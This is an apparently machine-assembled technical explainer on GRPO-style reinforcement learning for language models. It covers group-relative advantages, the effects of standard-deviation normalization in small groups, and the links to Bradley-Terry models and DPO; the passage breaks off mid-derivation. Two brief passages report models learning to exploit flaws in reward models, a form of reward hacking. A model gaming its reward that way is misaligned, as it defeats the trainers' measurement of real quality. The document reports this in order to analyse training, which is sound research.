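# What behavior group-relative reinforcement learning rewards when groups are small

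## How group-relative training scores an answer

Group-relative reinforcement learning further trains a language model that has already learned to write from a large body of text. The trainer samples several complete answers to one prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Each complete answer is a rollout, and the number of rollouts for the same prompt is the group size, written $G$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the best-known method of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO became famous with the reasoning model of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Developers of many open models have since adopted it, some with changes to the formula.

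An answer's score depends on the other answers in its group. The same text can gain probability in a group of weak answers and lose it in a group of strong ones. The reason for training this way comes from the older methods that GRPO simplifies.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call the model a policy and write that probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The aim is to raise the average reward of the answers the model gives. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to do so:

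$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over answers from the current model, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that most increases the log-probability of the answer $y$. The classical algorithm REINFORCE samples an answer, computes the change that would make it more likely, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward.

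Updates based on raw rewards are noisy. Suppose one answer earns 10 and another earns 11. Both rewards are positive, so the update raises the probability of whichever answer the trainer samples, and the better answer gains on the other only over many samples, because its updates are slightly larger. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward removes much of this noise. With a baseline of 10.5, sampling the first answer immediately lowers its probability, and sampling the second raises its probability.

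Subtracting the baseline $b$ from the reward does not change the average gradient, as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer. Probabilities sum to one, so the baseline's average contribution is $b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. Under suitable conditions, the baseline that removes the most noise is the average reward that the current model earns on that prompt, as Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*. The reward minus the baseline is an estimate of the advantage, the signed number that determines how strongly a rollout becomes more or less likely.

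The model's average reward on a prompt isn't known in advance, so the training method has to estimate it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual method before GRPO, trains a second neural network to do this, called the value model or critic. For language models this takes a lot of memory. The critic is typically about as large as the model in training, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) counts up to four models in memory at once: the one that writes the answers, a reference copy, the critic and the model that supplies the rewards. The critic's task is also awkward because it has to make a prediction at every token (a word or a piece of one), while the reward usually arrives only with the last token.

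GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline, instead of using a value model. This saves the memory and training that a value model needs, but requires generating more text. A mean over a handful of answers is a rough estimate.

### The GRPO advantage, worked through

For a group with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the GRPO advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

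and every token in the rollout receives the same $A_i$. The numerator alone is the mean-centered advantage. The denominator is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. In practice the code adds a small constant to it, so that a group of identical rewards does not lead to division by zero.

Suppose three of eight rollouts on a math question are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is $3/8 = 0.375$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1-0.375)/0.484 \approx 1.29$, and each wrong answer gets $(0-0.375)/0.484 \approx -0.77$. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group.

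If a judge scores four rollouts to an essay request at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the mean is 0.6. The deviations from it are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.4, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.09+0.01+0+0.16)/4} \approx 0.255$. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57. The third essay's score equals the group mean, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. If the other three essays had scored 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mean would have been 0.4 and the same essay would have received an advantage of about 1.26, more than the best essay received in the first group.

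(These figures divide by $G$ inside the square root. Code that divides by $G-1$ instead shrinks every advantage by a constant factor, about 6 percent for eight rollouts and 13 percent for four.)

### Dr. GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

Several variants still compare answers within a group but change how rewards are turned into scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which keeps the mean-centered advantage but does not divide it by the standard deviation. They argue that this division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because the rewards for those questions have a small standard deviation. They also removed the original GRPO objective's division by the length of each answer, which reinforces short correct answers more strongly per token and penalizes long wrong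 answers less. In their comparison on a small model, Dr. GRPO substantially shortened the wrong answers.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language models, uses the mean reward of the *other* rollouts in the group as its baseline. It excludes the answer's own reward because a baseline must not depend on the answer it applies to. Including that reward, as the plain group mean does, only rescales the advantage. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the RLOO advantage is exactly the mean-centered advantage times $G/(G-1)$ for every rollout in every group. That factor is 2 for a pair, 8/7 for a group of eight, and close to 1 for a large group.

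A constant like that hardly matters, because a change in the learning rate cancels it. With AdamW, the usual optimizer, even the learning rate can stay the same. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying all rewards by one constant leaves the updates practically unchanged when the objective contains no regularization term. The standard deviation does matter, because it varies from group to group and no single learning rate can cancel it. So the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO better than GRPO itself when it treats RLOO and GRPO as closely related methods that differ mainly in their regularizer and clipping.

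The third variant, *DAPO* (2025), comes from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It keeps GRPO's advantage formula, including the division by the standard deviation, but filters out groups whose rewards are all equal and whose advantages are therefore all zero. The trainer keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

For the math question with three correct answers out of eight, the four methods give these advantages:

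| Method | Treatment of the reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | subtract the group mean, divide by the standard deviation | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Dr. GRPO | subtract the group mean | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| RLOO | subtract the mean of the other seven | +0.714 | −0.429 |
| DAPO | as GRPO, after discarding silent groups | +1.29 | −0.77 |

Two further devices change the update but not the advantage. The first is clipping, which comes from PPO. Trainers often take several steps on one batch of rollouts, and clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability outside a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2 times its value at sampling time. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28 so that the probabilities of rare tokens can grow faster. Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling because the probabilities have not yet changed.

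The KL penalty discourages the trained model from moving far from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty matters most when the reward comes from a learned scorer that is accurate only near its own training data. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based check of the answer does not have this weakness, and many recipes for reasoning now omit the penalty. Others keep it but give it little weight. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), which trains models to call software tools, and *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains safety classifiers, both use a coefficient of 0.001.

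### Kinds of reward

Liu and colleagues use a binary reward of 1 if the answer contains the correct final result and 0 otherwise, and *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same rule. The choice of the two numbers makes no difference to GRPO. *DAPO* uses +1 and −1 instead, which doubles both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same.

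A graded reward can take many values. GRPO originally used graded rewards. *DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a reward model, a network that outputs a number for each answer. *DeepSeek-R1* later used rule-based checks for mathematics and code, and a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers for general requests, where no checker can settle what a helpful reply is. DeepSeek avoided reward models for the reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit their flaws in long training runs. Even for general requests, it used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Rewards can also come from a judge, a language model that evaluates the answers directly, as in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026).

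A secondary reward is a small term added to the main one. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), the reward is correctness plus 0.1 times a score for answer format. If both checks are pass-or-fail, a rollout can earn 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1. The model in *DeepSeek-R1* tended to mix English and Chinese while reasoning, so DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language to the reward. The term slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read.

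Added terms can be large. The length penalty in *DAPO* starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to −1 at 20,480, half the difference between the rewards for a right answer and a wrong one. Training adds every such term to the reward before comparing answers within the group, so the resulting advantage doesn't show which part of the reward produced it.

### How many answers trainers sample

The first GRPO run sampled 64 answers to each question. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* and *DAPO* both used 16. NVIDIA also used 16 in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which trains a much larger model to write olympiad proofs. Academic recipes more often use 8, and some use fewer.

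| Recipe | Year | Task | Group size | Length limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 2024 | mathematics | 64 | 1,024 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | 2025 | mathematics, code, logic | 16 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| *DAPO* | 2025 | mathematics | 16 | 20,480 |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 2025 | reasoning and agent tasks | 16 | about 49,000 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | 2026 | safety classification | 16 | 512 |
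| *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* | 2026 | olympiad proofs | 16 | 131,072 |
| *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* | 2026 | tool calls | 8 | 1,024 |
| *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* | 2026 | reasoning | 8 | 600 |
| *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* | 2026 | mathematics | 8 | 2,560 or 6,144 |
| *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* | 2026 | passing as human | 4 | 768 |

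Much of the fall in group size from 64 is explained by the far longer answers shown in the last column, because generating answers takes the largest share of the computing. A full DeepSeekMath group could run to 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 tokens, which is the limit for a *single* rollout in the later part of R1-Zero's training. In the olympiad recipe, one group of 16 can reach about 2.1 million tokens, and each batch holds 128 such groups. That run uses 128 nodes to generate text, another 128 to update the model, and 16 more to judge the proofs. Where training waits for a whole batch to finish, the few longest rollouts largely determine how long the wait is.

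Length cannot be the whole story, though, since several of the recipes with 8 or 4 rollouts have short answers. Another pressure comes from the number of prompts. A budget of 2,048 rollouts per step covers 32 prompts in groups of 64, 128 prompts in groups of 16, or 256 in groups of 8. Gong and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. For the leave-one-out version and a fixed number of rollouts, the group size that gives the most accurate gradient is

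$$G^{*} = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the gradient differs from prompt to prompt and $c_3$ collects the part of the sampling noise within a prompt that larger groups suppress. Eight is the best size when $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$, and 16 when it is 225 times. An earlier analysis by overlapping authors, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, held that the best size depends only on the training data and the model's architecture. Gong and colleagues measured it shifting in the course of training, and recommend re-estimating it as training goes on.

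Few trainers calculate what group size to use. Gong and colleagues say the choice is usually made by trial and error, Bay and Yearick say it is made by convention, and the published reasons support both descriptions. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), which trains a model to locate items on a screen, compared groups of 4, 8 and 32 and got average scores of 63.4, 63.3 and 63.5. Those gaps are too small to rank the three sizes. The researchers rejected 32 as not worth the computing time and 4 as potentially unstable, and chose 8 partly because recent work had done the same. *Search-E1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with a search engine, uses groups of 5 to match competing methods. Reducing the size to 3 lowered its score by 0.9 points, because such small groups often contain only successes or only failures.

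## What remains of the reward after a small group is normalized

With two rollouts in a group, GRPO preserves only which reward is higher. A group of eight preserves more, but when one reward differs from seven similar ones, normalization still removes nearly all information about the size of the gap.

### Two answers leave only the order

Suppose one answer's reward is higher than the other's by a margin $d$. The mean lies halfway between them, so the deviations are $+d/2$ and $-d/2$. Their standard deviation is

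$$\sqrt{\frac{(d/2)^2+(d/2)^2}{2}} = \frac{d}{2}$$

In a group of two, dividing each reward's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse, regardless of the gap between them. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 therefore lead to the same update as scores of 1 and 0. In a tie the formula gives 0/0, and the advantage is zero by convention. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write the result as $A_i = \operatorname{sign}(r_i - r_j)$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two rewards. They point out that GRPO with pairs therefore learns from the same kind of information as methods that train on choices between two answers, even when the reward is finely graded.

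In code that divides by $G-1$ inside the square root, a pair's advantages are about +0.71 and −0.71 instead. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this version in an example with two pass-or-fail rewards added together, so a rollout can earn 0, 1 or 2. The reward pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of (−0.71, +0.71). The update is therefore no stronger when one answer passes both checks and the other passes neither than when one passes a single check and the other passes neither.

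The small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator makes the advantage depend slightly on the margin $d$, so the better answer's advantage is $d/(d+2\varepsilon)$ instead of 1. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$, and Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, set it to $10^{-4}$. Even with the larger value, a margin of 0.01 gives an advantage of 0.98, and the advantage falls to one half only when the margin shrinks to 0.0002. A reward model with continuous output can occasionally produce a nonzero margin that small, but a judge that grades in steps of 0.1 cannot.

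### Three or more answers

Normalization removes only the mean and standard deviation of a group's rewards. With those two numbers, one could recover every reward as $r_i = \text{mean} + \text{std} \times A_i$. A group of $G$ rewards therefore keeps its order and $G-2$ further numbers, so a pair keeps only its order.

The same count follows from the geometry. The advantages in a group sum to zero. Unless all the rewards are equal, the squared advantages sum to $G$, because the average squared deviation is the square of the standard deviation. The vector of advantages then has length $\sqrt{G}$, and only its direction can vary.

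With three answers, the one number left is the position of the middle reward between the other two. Call it $t$, running from 0 (level with the lowest) to 1 (level with the highest). Whatever the actual rewards, the advantages of the lowest, middle and highest answers are then

$$\frac{-(1+t)}{\sqrt{2(1-t+t^2)}},\qquad \frac{2t-1}{\sqrt{2(1-t+t^2)}},\qquad \frac{2-t}{\sqrt{2(1-t+t^2)}}$$

| Rewards | Lowest answer | Middle answer | Highest answer |
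|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 1 | −0.82 | −0.59 | +1.41 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | −1.41 | +0.59 | +0.82 |

The best answer earns 1 in all three groups and beats the worst by the same amount, but its advantage is 1.7 times as large in the first group as in the last. Training pushes the middle answer down in the first group and up in the last, because its advantage depends on the ratio of the margins between the rewards. The size of the margins has no effect, so rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.60 produce the same advantages as the first row, even though they span only a tenth of a point.

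As groups grow, the mean and standard deviation of their rewards approach fixed values for the prompt. In the limit Vojnovic and Yun derive, an answer's advantage is proportional to how far its reward is above or below the model's average, and all answers to that prompt share the same divisor. In a small group, the divisor varies between draws and depends heavily on each answer's own reward, so an unusually high reward increases the standard deviation and thereby limits that answer's advantage.

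*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a reward with a bonus for diversity, under which training settles on a mix of two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation shifts that mix by up to 0.19, and the shift neither rises nor falls steadily with group size. It has no closed form, so the researchers computed it numerically. The models they trained with groups of 4 and 8 ended within 0.01 of the computed values.

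### A ceiling on every advantage

Because the arrow's length is fixed, no single advantage can grow without limit. Suppose one answer has advantage $a$. The other $G-1$ advantages must sum to $-a$, and their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, at $-a/(G-1)$ each. All the squares together make $G$, so

$$a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1} \le G \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |a| \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

This is Samuelson's inequality. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) derives the same bound for GRPO with binary rewards, but the proof above makes no assumption about the reward, so the bound is the same whether an answer scores one point or a thousand points above the rest of its group.

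An advantage reaches the ceiling only when all the other answers in the group have equal rewards. If the remaining answer's reward differs from theirs, its advantage is exactly $+\sqrt{G-1}$ when its reward is higher and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ when it is lower, regardless of the size of the difference.

| Group size | Numbers left besides the order | Advantage of a lone better answer | Advantage of each rival | Mean-centered advantage of the lone answer, for margin $d$ |
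|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 $d$ |
| 4 | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 $d$ |
| 8 | 6 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 $d$ |
| 16 | 14 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.94 $d$ |

In most groups, the largest advantage stays well below the ceiling. *GOPO* (2026) shows that, for rewards without extreme outliers, it grows on average no faster than $\sqrt{\log G}$, up to a constant. The paper's method deliberately discards the margins between rewards and computes advantages from their ranks, which keeps the advantages between −2 and 2 at any group size.

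### The lone deviator

If seven essays score 0.60 and the eighth scores 0.61, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65. A score of 0.99 would give it the same advantage, while 0.59 would give it −2.65. A change of 0.02 in one score can therefore move the advantage from its maximum to its minimum.

Li and colleagues met this problem while training models to recommend films. Their data come from Reddit threads in which several people answer one request, and one natural reward for a recommended title is the share of those people who named it. Suppose only one of eight sampled lists contains a title that anyone named. That title gets the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named it or all 40 did. In one run with this reward, the model drifted far from its starting point, with the KL divergence (the distance that a KL penalty limits) rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different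 model, trained with an added control on the length of its lists, learned normally from the same reward. Li and colleagues therefore describe the amplification as a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

Real rivals seldom have exactly equal rewards. Suppose the other $G-1$ answers have rewards with standard deviation $s$, and the remaining answer lies a distance $d$ above their mean. Its advantage works out to

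$$A = \sqrt{G-1}\;\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+G\,s^2}}$$

In a group of eight, where $s$ is the spread among the rivals, a lead of one $s$ gives an advantage of 0.88, three give 1.93, five give 2.30 and ten give 2.55. The size of the lead matters while it is comparable to $s$ but hardly matters beyond that, since doubling it from five to ten raises the advantage by only 11 percent. A pair is the extreme case of the same formula. A single rival has no spread, so $s$ is zero and any lead gives the maximum advantage.

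Rare behaviors are usually compared in this way. A habit found in 2 percent of the model's answers appears in about 15 percent of groups of eight, and in 93 percent of those groups it appears exactly once. If the judge scores the other seven answers about equally, the update depends only on whether the answer with the habit scored above or below them. Over many groups, the habit's reward then depends on how often it scores higher (its win probability), not on the margin.

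Groups in which one answer differs from the rest are common, at least in mathematics. Yoo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 5,000 problems from four models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Among groups with both right and wrong answers, 48 percent from the smallest model and 33 percent from the largest had only one answer that differed from the rest, usually a correct one. These rewards were binary, so the gap between the odd answer's reward and the others' was always the same size. With graded rewards the gap can vary, but normalization removes that variation when all the other rewards in the group are equal.

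Small differences between graded rewards can also come from flaws in the scorer. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes reward models for image generators that give nearly identical scores to all the images in a group. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns the small gaps between scores into full-sized advantages, and the generator learns to exploit quirks of the reward model. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage". *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) gives the general rule that a reward error of fixed size disturbs the normalized advantages more when the group's rewards are less spread out.

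### What mean-centering keeps

Without division by the standard deviation, an answer's advantage stays in the units of the reward. If two answers' rewards differ by $d$, their advantages are $+d/2$ and $-d/2$, so in the *GDPO* example the pair (0, 1) gives ±0.5 and the pair (0, 2) gives ±1. In a group of eight where seven answers tie and one differs by $d$, that one gets $0.875\,d$. Subtracting the mean removes only the group's overall reward level.

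Group size also doesn't change what the model learns to prefer. Vojnovic and Yun show that with mean-centered advantages, training favors answers according to their expected reward at any $G$. Group size only scales that preference, by a factor of $1-1/G$, which is one half for a group of two.

Keeping the margins did not help in every experiment. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Their method, which normalizes each reward separately before adding them, ended higher than GRPO on both. Across five runs, the mean-centered version of GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, improved correctness as much as their method did but failed to converge on the format. Dividing by the standard deviation may have made the format learnable. When all the answers in a group are equally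 correct, GRPO enlarges a one-point difference in format to a full-sized advantage, while mean-centering alone leaves it small compared with the correctness differences in other groups.

### The case for dividing

The simplest argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that rewards on different prompts don't share a scale. A judge might score poems between 0.2 and 0.9 but every summary between 0.70 and 0.75. If we only subtracted the mean, the poems would account for nearly all of the training. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each group the same total weight, and it lets a trainer change the units of the reward without retuning anything else.

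Weighting groups equally is a drawback when a wider spread of rewards means that more is at stake. In *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan safe trajectories, the groups with unsafe plans had the widest spread, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation shrank the updates that mattered most for safety. *Plan-R1* divides by a fixed constant instead.

They needed the constant because dropping the division also makes the updates smaller. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most one half, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. When one of eight binary rewards differs from the rest, the factor is about three, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates. If the trainer has tuned a KL penalty to the larger advantages, the penalty dominates once the advantages shrink. An experiment that only removes the division can therefore make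 mean-centering look worse than it is.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a deeper argument based on curvature, which measures how quickly an objective's slope changes. Where the slope changes quickly, a long step overshoots. The paper assumes that each question has one correct answer, which the language model finds with success rate $p$. It proves that the curvature for that question is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, the variance of the binary reward. Longer steps are therefore safe on questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right, and dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ lengthens the steps on those questions.

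From this they derive a better guarantee on learning speed than plain REINFORCE has, provided that the standard deviation, averaged over questions and training steps, stays below 0.4. A success rate of 20 or 80 percent gives exactly 0.4. The proof assumes that the trainer knows the exact gradient and standard deviation, and that updates on different questions do not interfere. Ge and colleagues found the last assumption nearly true at the start of training and false by the end. They also prove a guarantee without that assumption, but for a modified algorithm that samples questions in proportion to their standard deviation.

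*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reports experiments with groups of eight. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics, GRPO and the mean-centered version were level for the first 100 steps. By step 300, GRPO led by about 3 percentage points on easier questions and 7 on harder ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, the final results were too close to tell the two methods apart. An earlier version of the paper's abstract said that dividing by the standard deviation helps "consistently", and the later experiments narrow that claim.

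A trainer can keep the margins and still get comparable units by dividing every group by one standard deviation computed over the whole batch. Li and colleagues tried this on their film recommender. GRPO's usual within-group scaling still did slightly better on the smallest model, by 0.69 points of recall with a binary reward and 0.58 with the graded one. On larger models, where they compared the two methods only for the binary reward, the choice of scaling made no difference. Most of the evidence for dividing within the group comes from binary rewards, which have no margins to preserve.

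The curvature argument also weakens as groups shrink, because the trainer has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few answers. With binary rewards that estimate can take only a few values. By a formula from Li and colleagues, the largest nonzero value is $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$ times the smallest. This ratio limits how far the division can adjust the step from one question to another:

| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
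|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio between step adjustments | 1 | 1.15 | 1.51 | 2.07 | 4.03 |

For pairs there is no adjustment. Every pair with one right and one wrong answer has a standard deviation of one half, so dividing by it only doubles the mean-centered advantage. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing by averaging over many pairs. A correct answer's average advantage is $1-p$ and a wrong one's is $-p$, without the factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ that appears in large groups. With binary rewards, normalizing a pair therefore has the same effect as changing the learning rate. With graded rewards, it erases the size of the gap between the two rewards and still provides none of the adjustment that the curvature argument requires.

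## Small groups reward winning often, not scoring well on average

In a group of two, GRPO gives the better answer +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between them. A single pair carries little information, but training averages over many thousands of pairs. Vojnovic and Yun found that, on average, an answer gains probability according to how often it beats the model's other answers, regardless of the margin.

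### From single contests to a win probability

Fix one prompt and one answer $y$ with reward $r$. The trainer draws the rival independently from the current model, so the rival's reward $r'$ is a random draw from the rewards the model usually earns on that prompt. The advantage of $y$ is then $\operatorname{sign}(r-r')$, or zero in a tie, and averaging it over rivals gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A(y)] = P(r > r') - P(r < r')$$

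An answer that beats 55 percent of its rivals, ties with 15 percent and loses to 30 percent has an expected advantage of $0.55-0.30=+0.25$. This value depends only on how often the answer wins and loses. If ties never happen, the win and loss probabilities sum to one, so the expected advantage becomes $2P(r>r')-1$ and the update depends only on the win probability.

The formula also holds when the reward is random, as when a judge scores the same text differently on different days. It holds for behaviors too, where a behavior is any feature that many answers share, such as hedging or taking a shortcut. A behavior's expected advantage is the average over the answers that show it, which equals its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Even with a consistent scorer, those answers earn different rewards, and this variation allows one behavior to win more often than another but have a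 lower average reward.

Vojnovic and Yun leave clipping out of the analysis, which doesn't change the result on the first step after sampling, and they treat the KL penalty as a separate term. The formula also assumes that an answer's reward doesn't depend on the other answer in the pair. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* covers rewards that break this assumption. If the reward includes a bonus for being different from the other answer, both answers earn the same bonus, so it cancels in $r-r'$ and has no effect on training.

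Each answer is compared with another from the current model, so winning gets harder as the model improves. An answer that wins 80 percent of its comparisons early in training may win only half of them later, even though its reward is the same.

### Borda, Thurstone and Bradley-Terry

Statisticians who study paired comparisons have long used nearly the same quantity, called the Borda score, which is an item's average chance of beating the other items. The standard score counts every opponent equally, while in a GRPO pair each opponent counts in proportion to how often the model produces it. Without ties, the expected advantage is twice this weighted Borda score, minus one.

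The weighting can decide the result. Take three behaviors whose rewards are each equally likely to be one of three numbers:

| Behavior | Possible rewards | Mean | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B, in 5 of 9 combinations |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C, in 5 of 9 combinations |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A, in 5 of 9 combinations |

All three behaviors have the same mean reward, so a trainer who cares about average reward should have no preference among them. If the model uses each a third of the time, training on pairs favors none of them either. If it uses A half the time and B and C a quarter each, C has an expected advantage of about +0.03 and B of about −0.03. C gains only because it tends to beat A, the most common behavior.

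Two classical models describe conditions under which such cycles can't occur. In Louis Thurstone's model from the 1920s, an item's quality on a given occasion is a draw from a bell curve around a fixed mean, and the higher draw wins. The chance that item 1 beats item 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and spreads and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The item with the higher mean always has the better than even chance. If all the spreads are equal, ranking by Borda score gives the same order as ranking by mean. So when the scorer's noise is symmetric and about equally large for every answer, rewarding wins and rewarding averages come to much the same thing.

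The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a fixed score $s$ and sets $P(1 \succ 2) = 1/(1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)})$. Developers usually train reward models by finding the scores that, under this formula, best fit people's choices between pairs of answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the transitivity that such models impose a decisive disadvantage, since real preferences can run in cycles. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a more general model that scores each *pair* of answers, and it reduces to Bradley-Terry when a pair's score is one answer's score minus the other's.

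Even if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences perfectly, a behavior can have a higher average score than its rival and still lose more often than it wins. Suppose 40 percent of the answers showing some behavior score +6 and the other 60 percent score −2, for an average of 1.2. Against a rival with a fixed score of 0, the +6 answers win 99.8 percent of the time and the −2 answers win 11.9 percent, so the behavior wins 47 percent of its contests overall. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general point that maximizing a Bradley-Terry score can conflict with maximizing preference even when the model is exact.

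Munos and colleagues replace the score with a preference model, which reads two answers and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They train toward a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They sample one answer from the current model and another from an opponent, then push the first answer's probability up or down in proportion to its chance of being preferred minus one half. In the self-play version, the opponent is the current model. The push on an answer, averaged over the opponent's answers, is then its win probability minus one half, which is half its expected advantage in a GRPO pair. Vojnovic and Yun note this match.

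The two methods' objectives have the same form, but they can still differ on what counts as a win. Suppose a reward model scores one answer 0.04 higher than another. Under Bradley-Terry, that gap means about 51 percent of people prefer the first answer. Nash learning would push toward it with a strength of 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.01. GRPO with a group of two would give it the full +1 every time, because its score is always higher. The two methods agree only if the reward is noisy enough that each answer scores higher as often as people prefer it.

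In tests by Munos and colleagues on a summarization task, self-play also did worse than training the model against a blend of its current and initial versions, with a weight of one eighth on the initial one. The model trained against the blend won 59 percent of comparisons with the self-play model, as judged by a large language model. They did not tune the methods separately, so the size of that lead means little. GRPO doesn't use such a blend, because it draws both answers from the current model.

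### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

Wu and colleagues compare GRPO with a different pairwise method and put their conclusion in the title, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It trains on a fixed collection of answer pairs in which people have marked the better one, and it needs neither a reward model nor sampling during training. For any answer $y$, let $h(y)$ be its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, define

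$$z = \beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]$$

where $\beta$ sets how closely the trained model must stay to the reference model. The number $z$ measures how far training has already moved the model toward the preferred answer. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function.

The resemblance shows up in the gradients. Leaving aside the division by length in the original GRPO objective, the first update on a pair moves the parameters in these directions:

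$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \tfrac12\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

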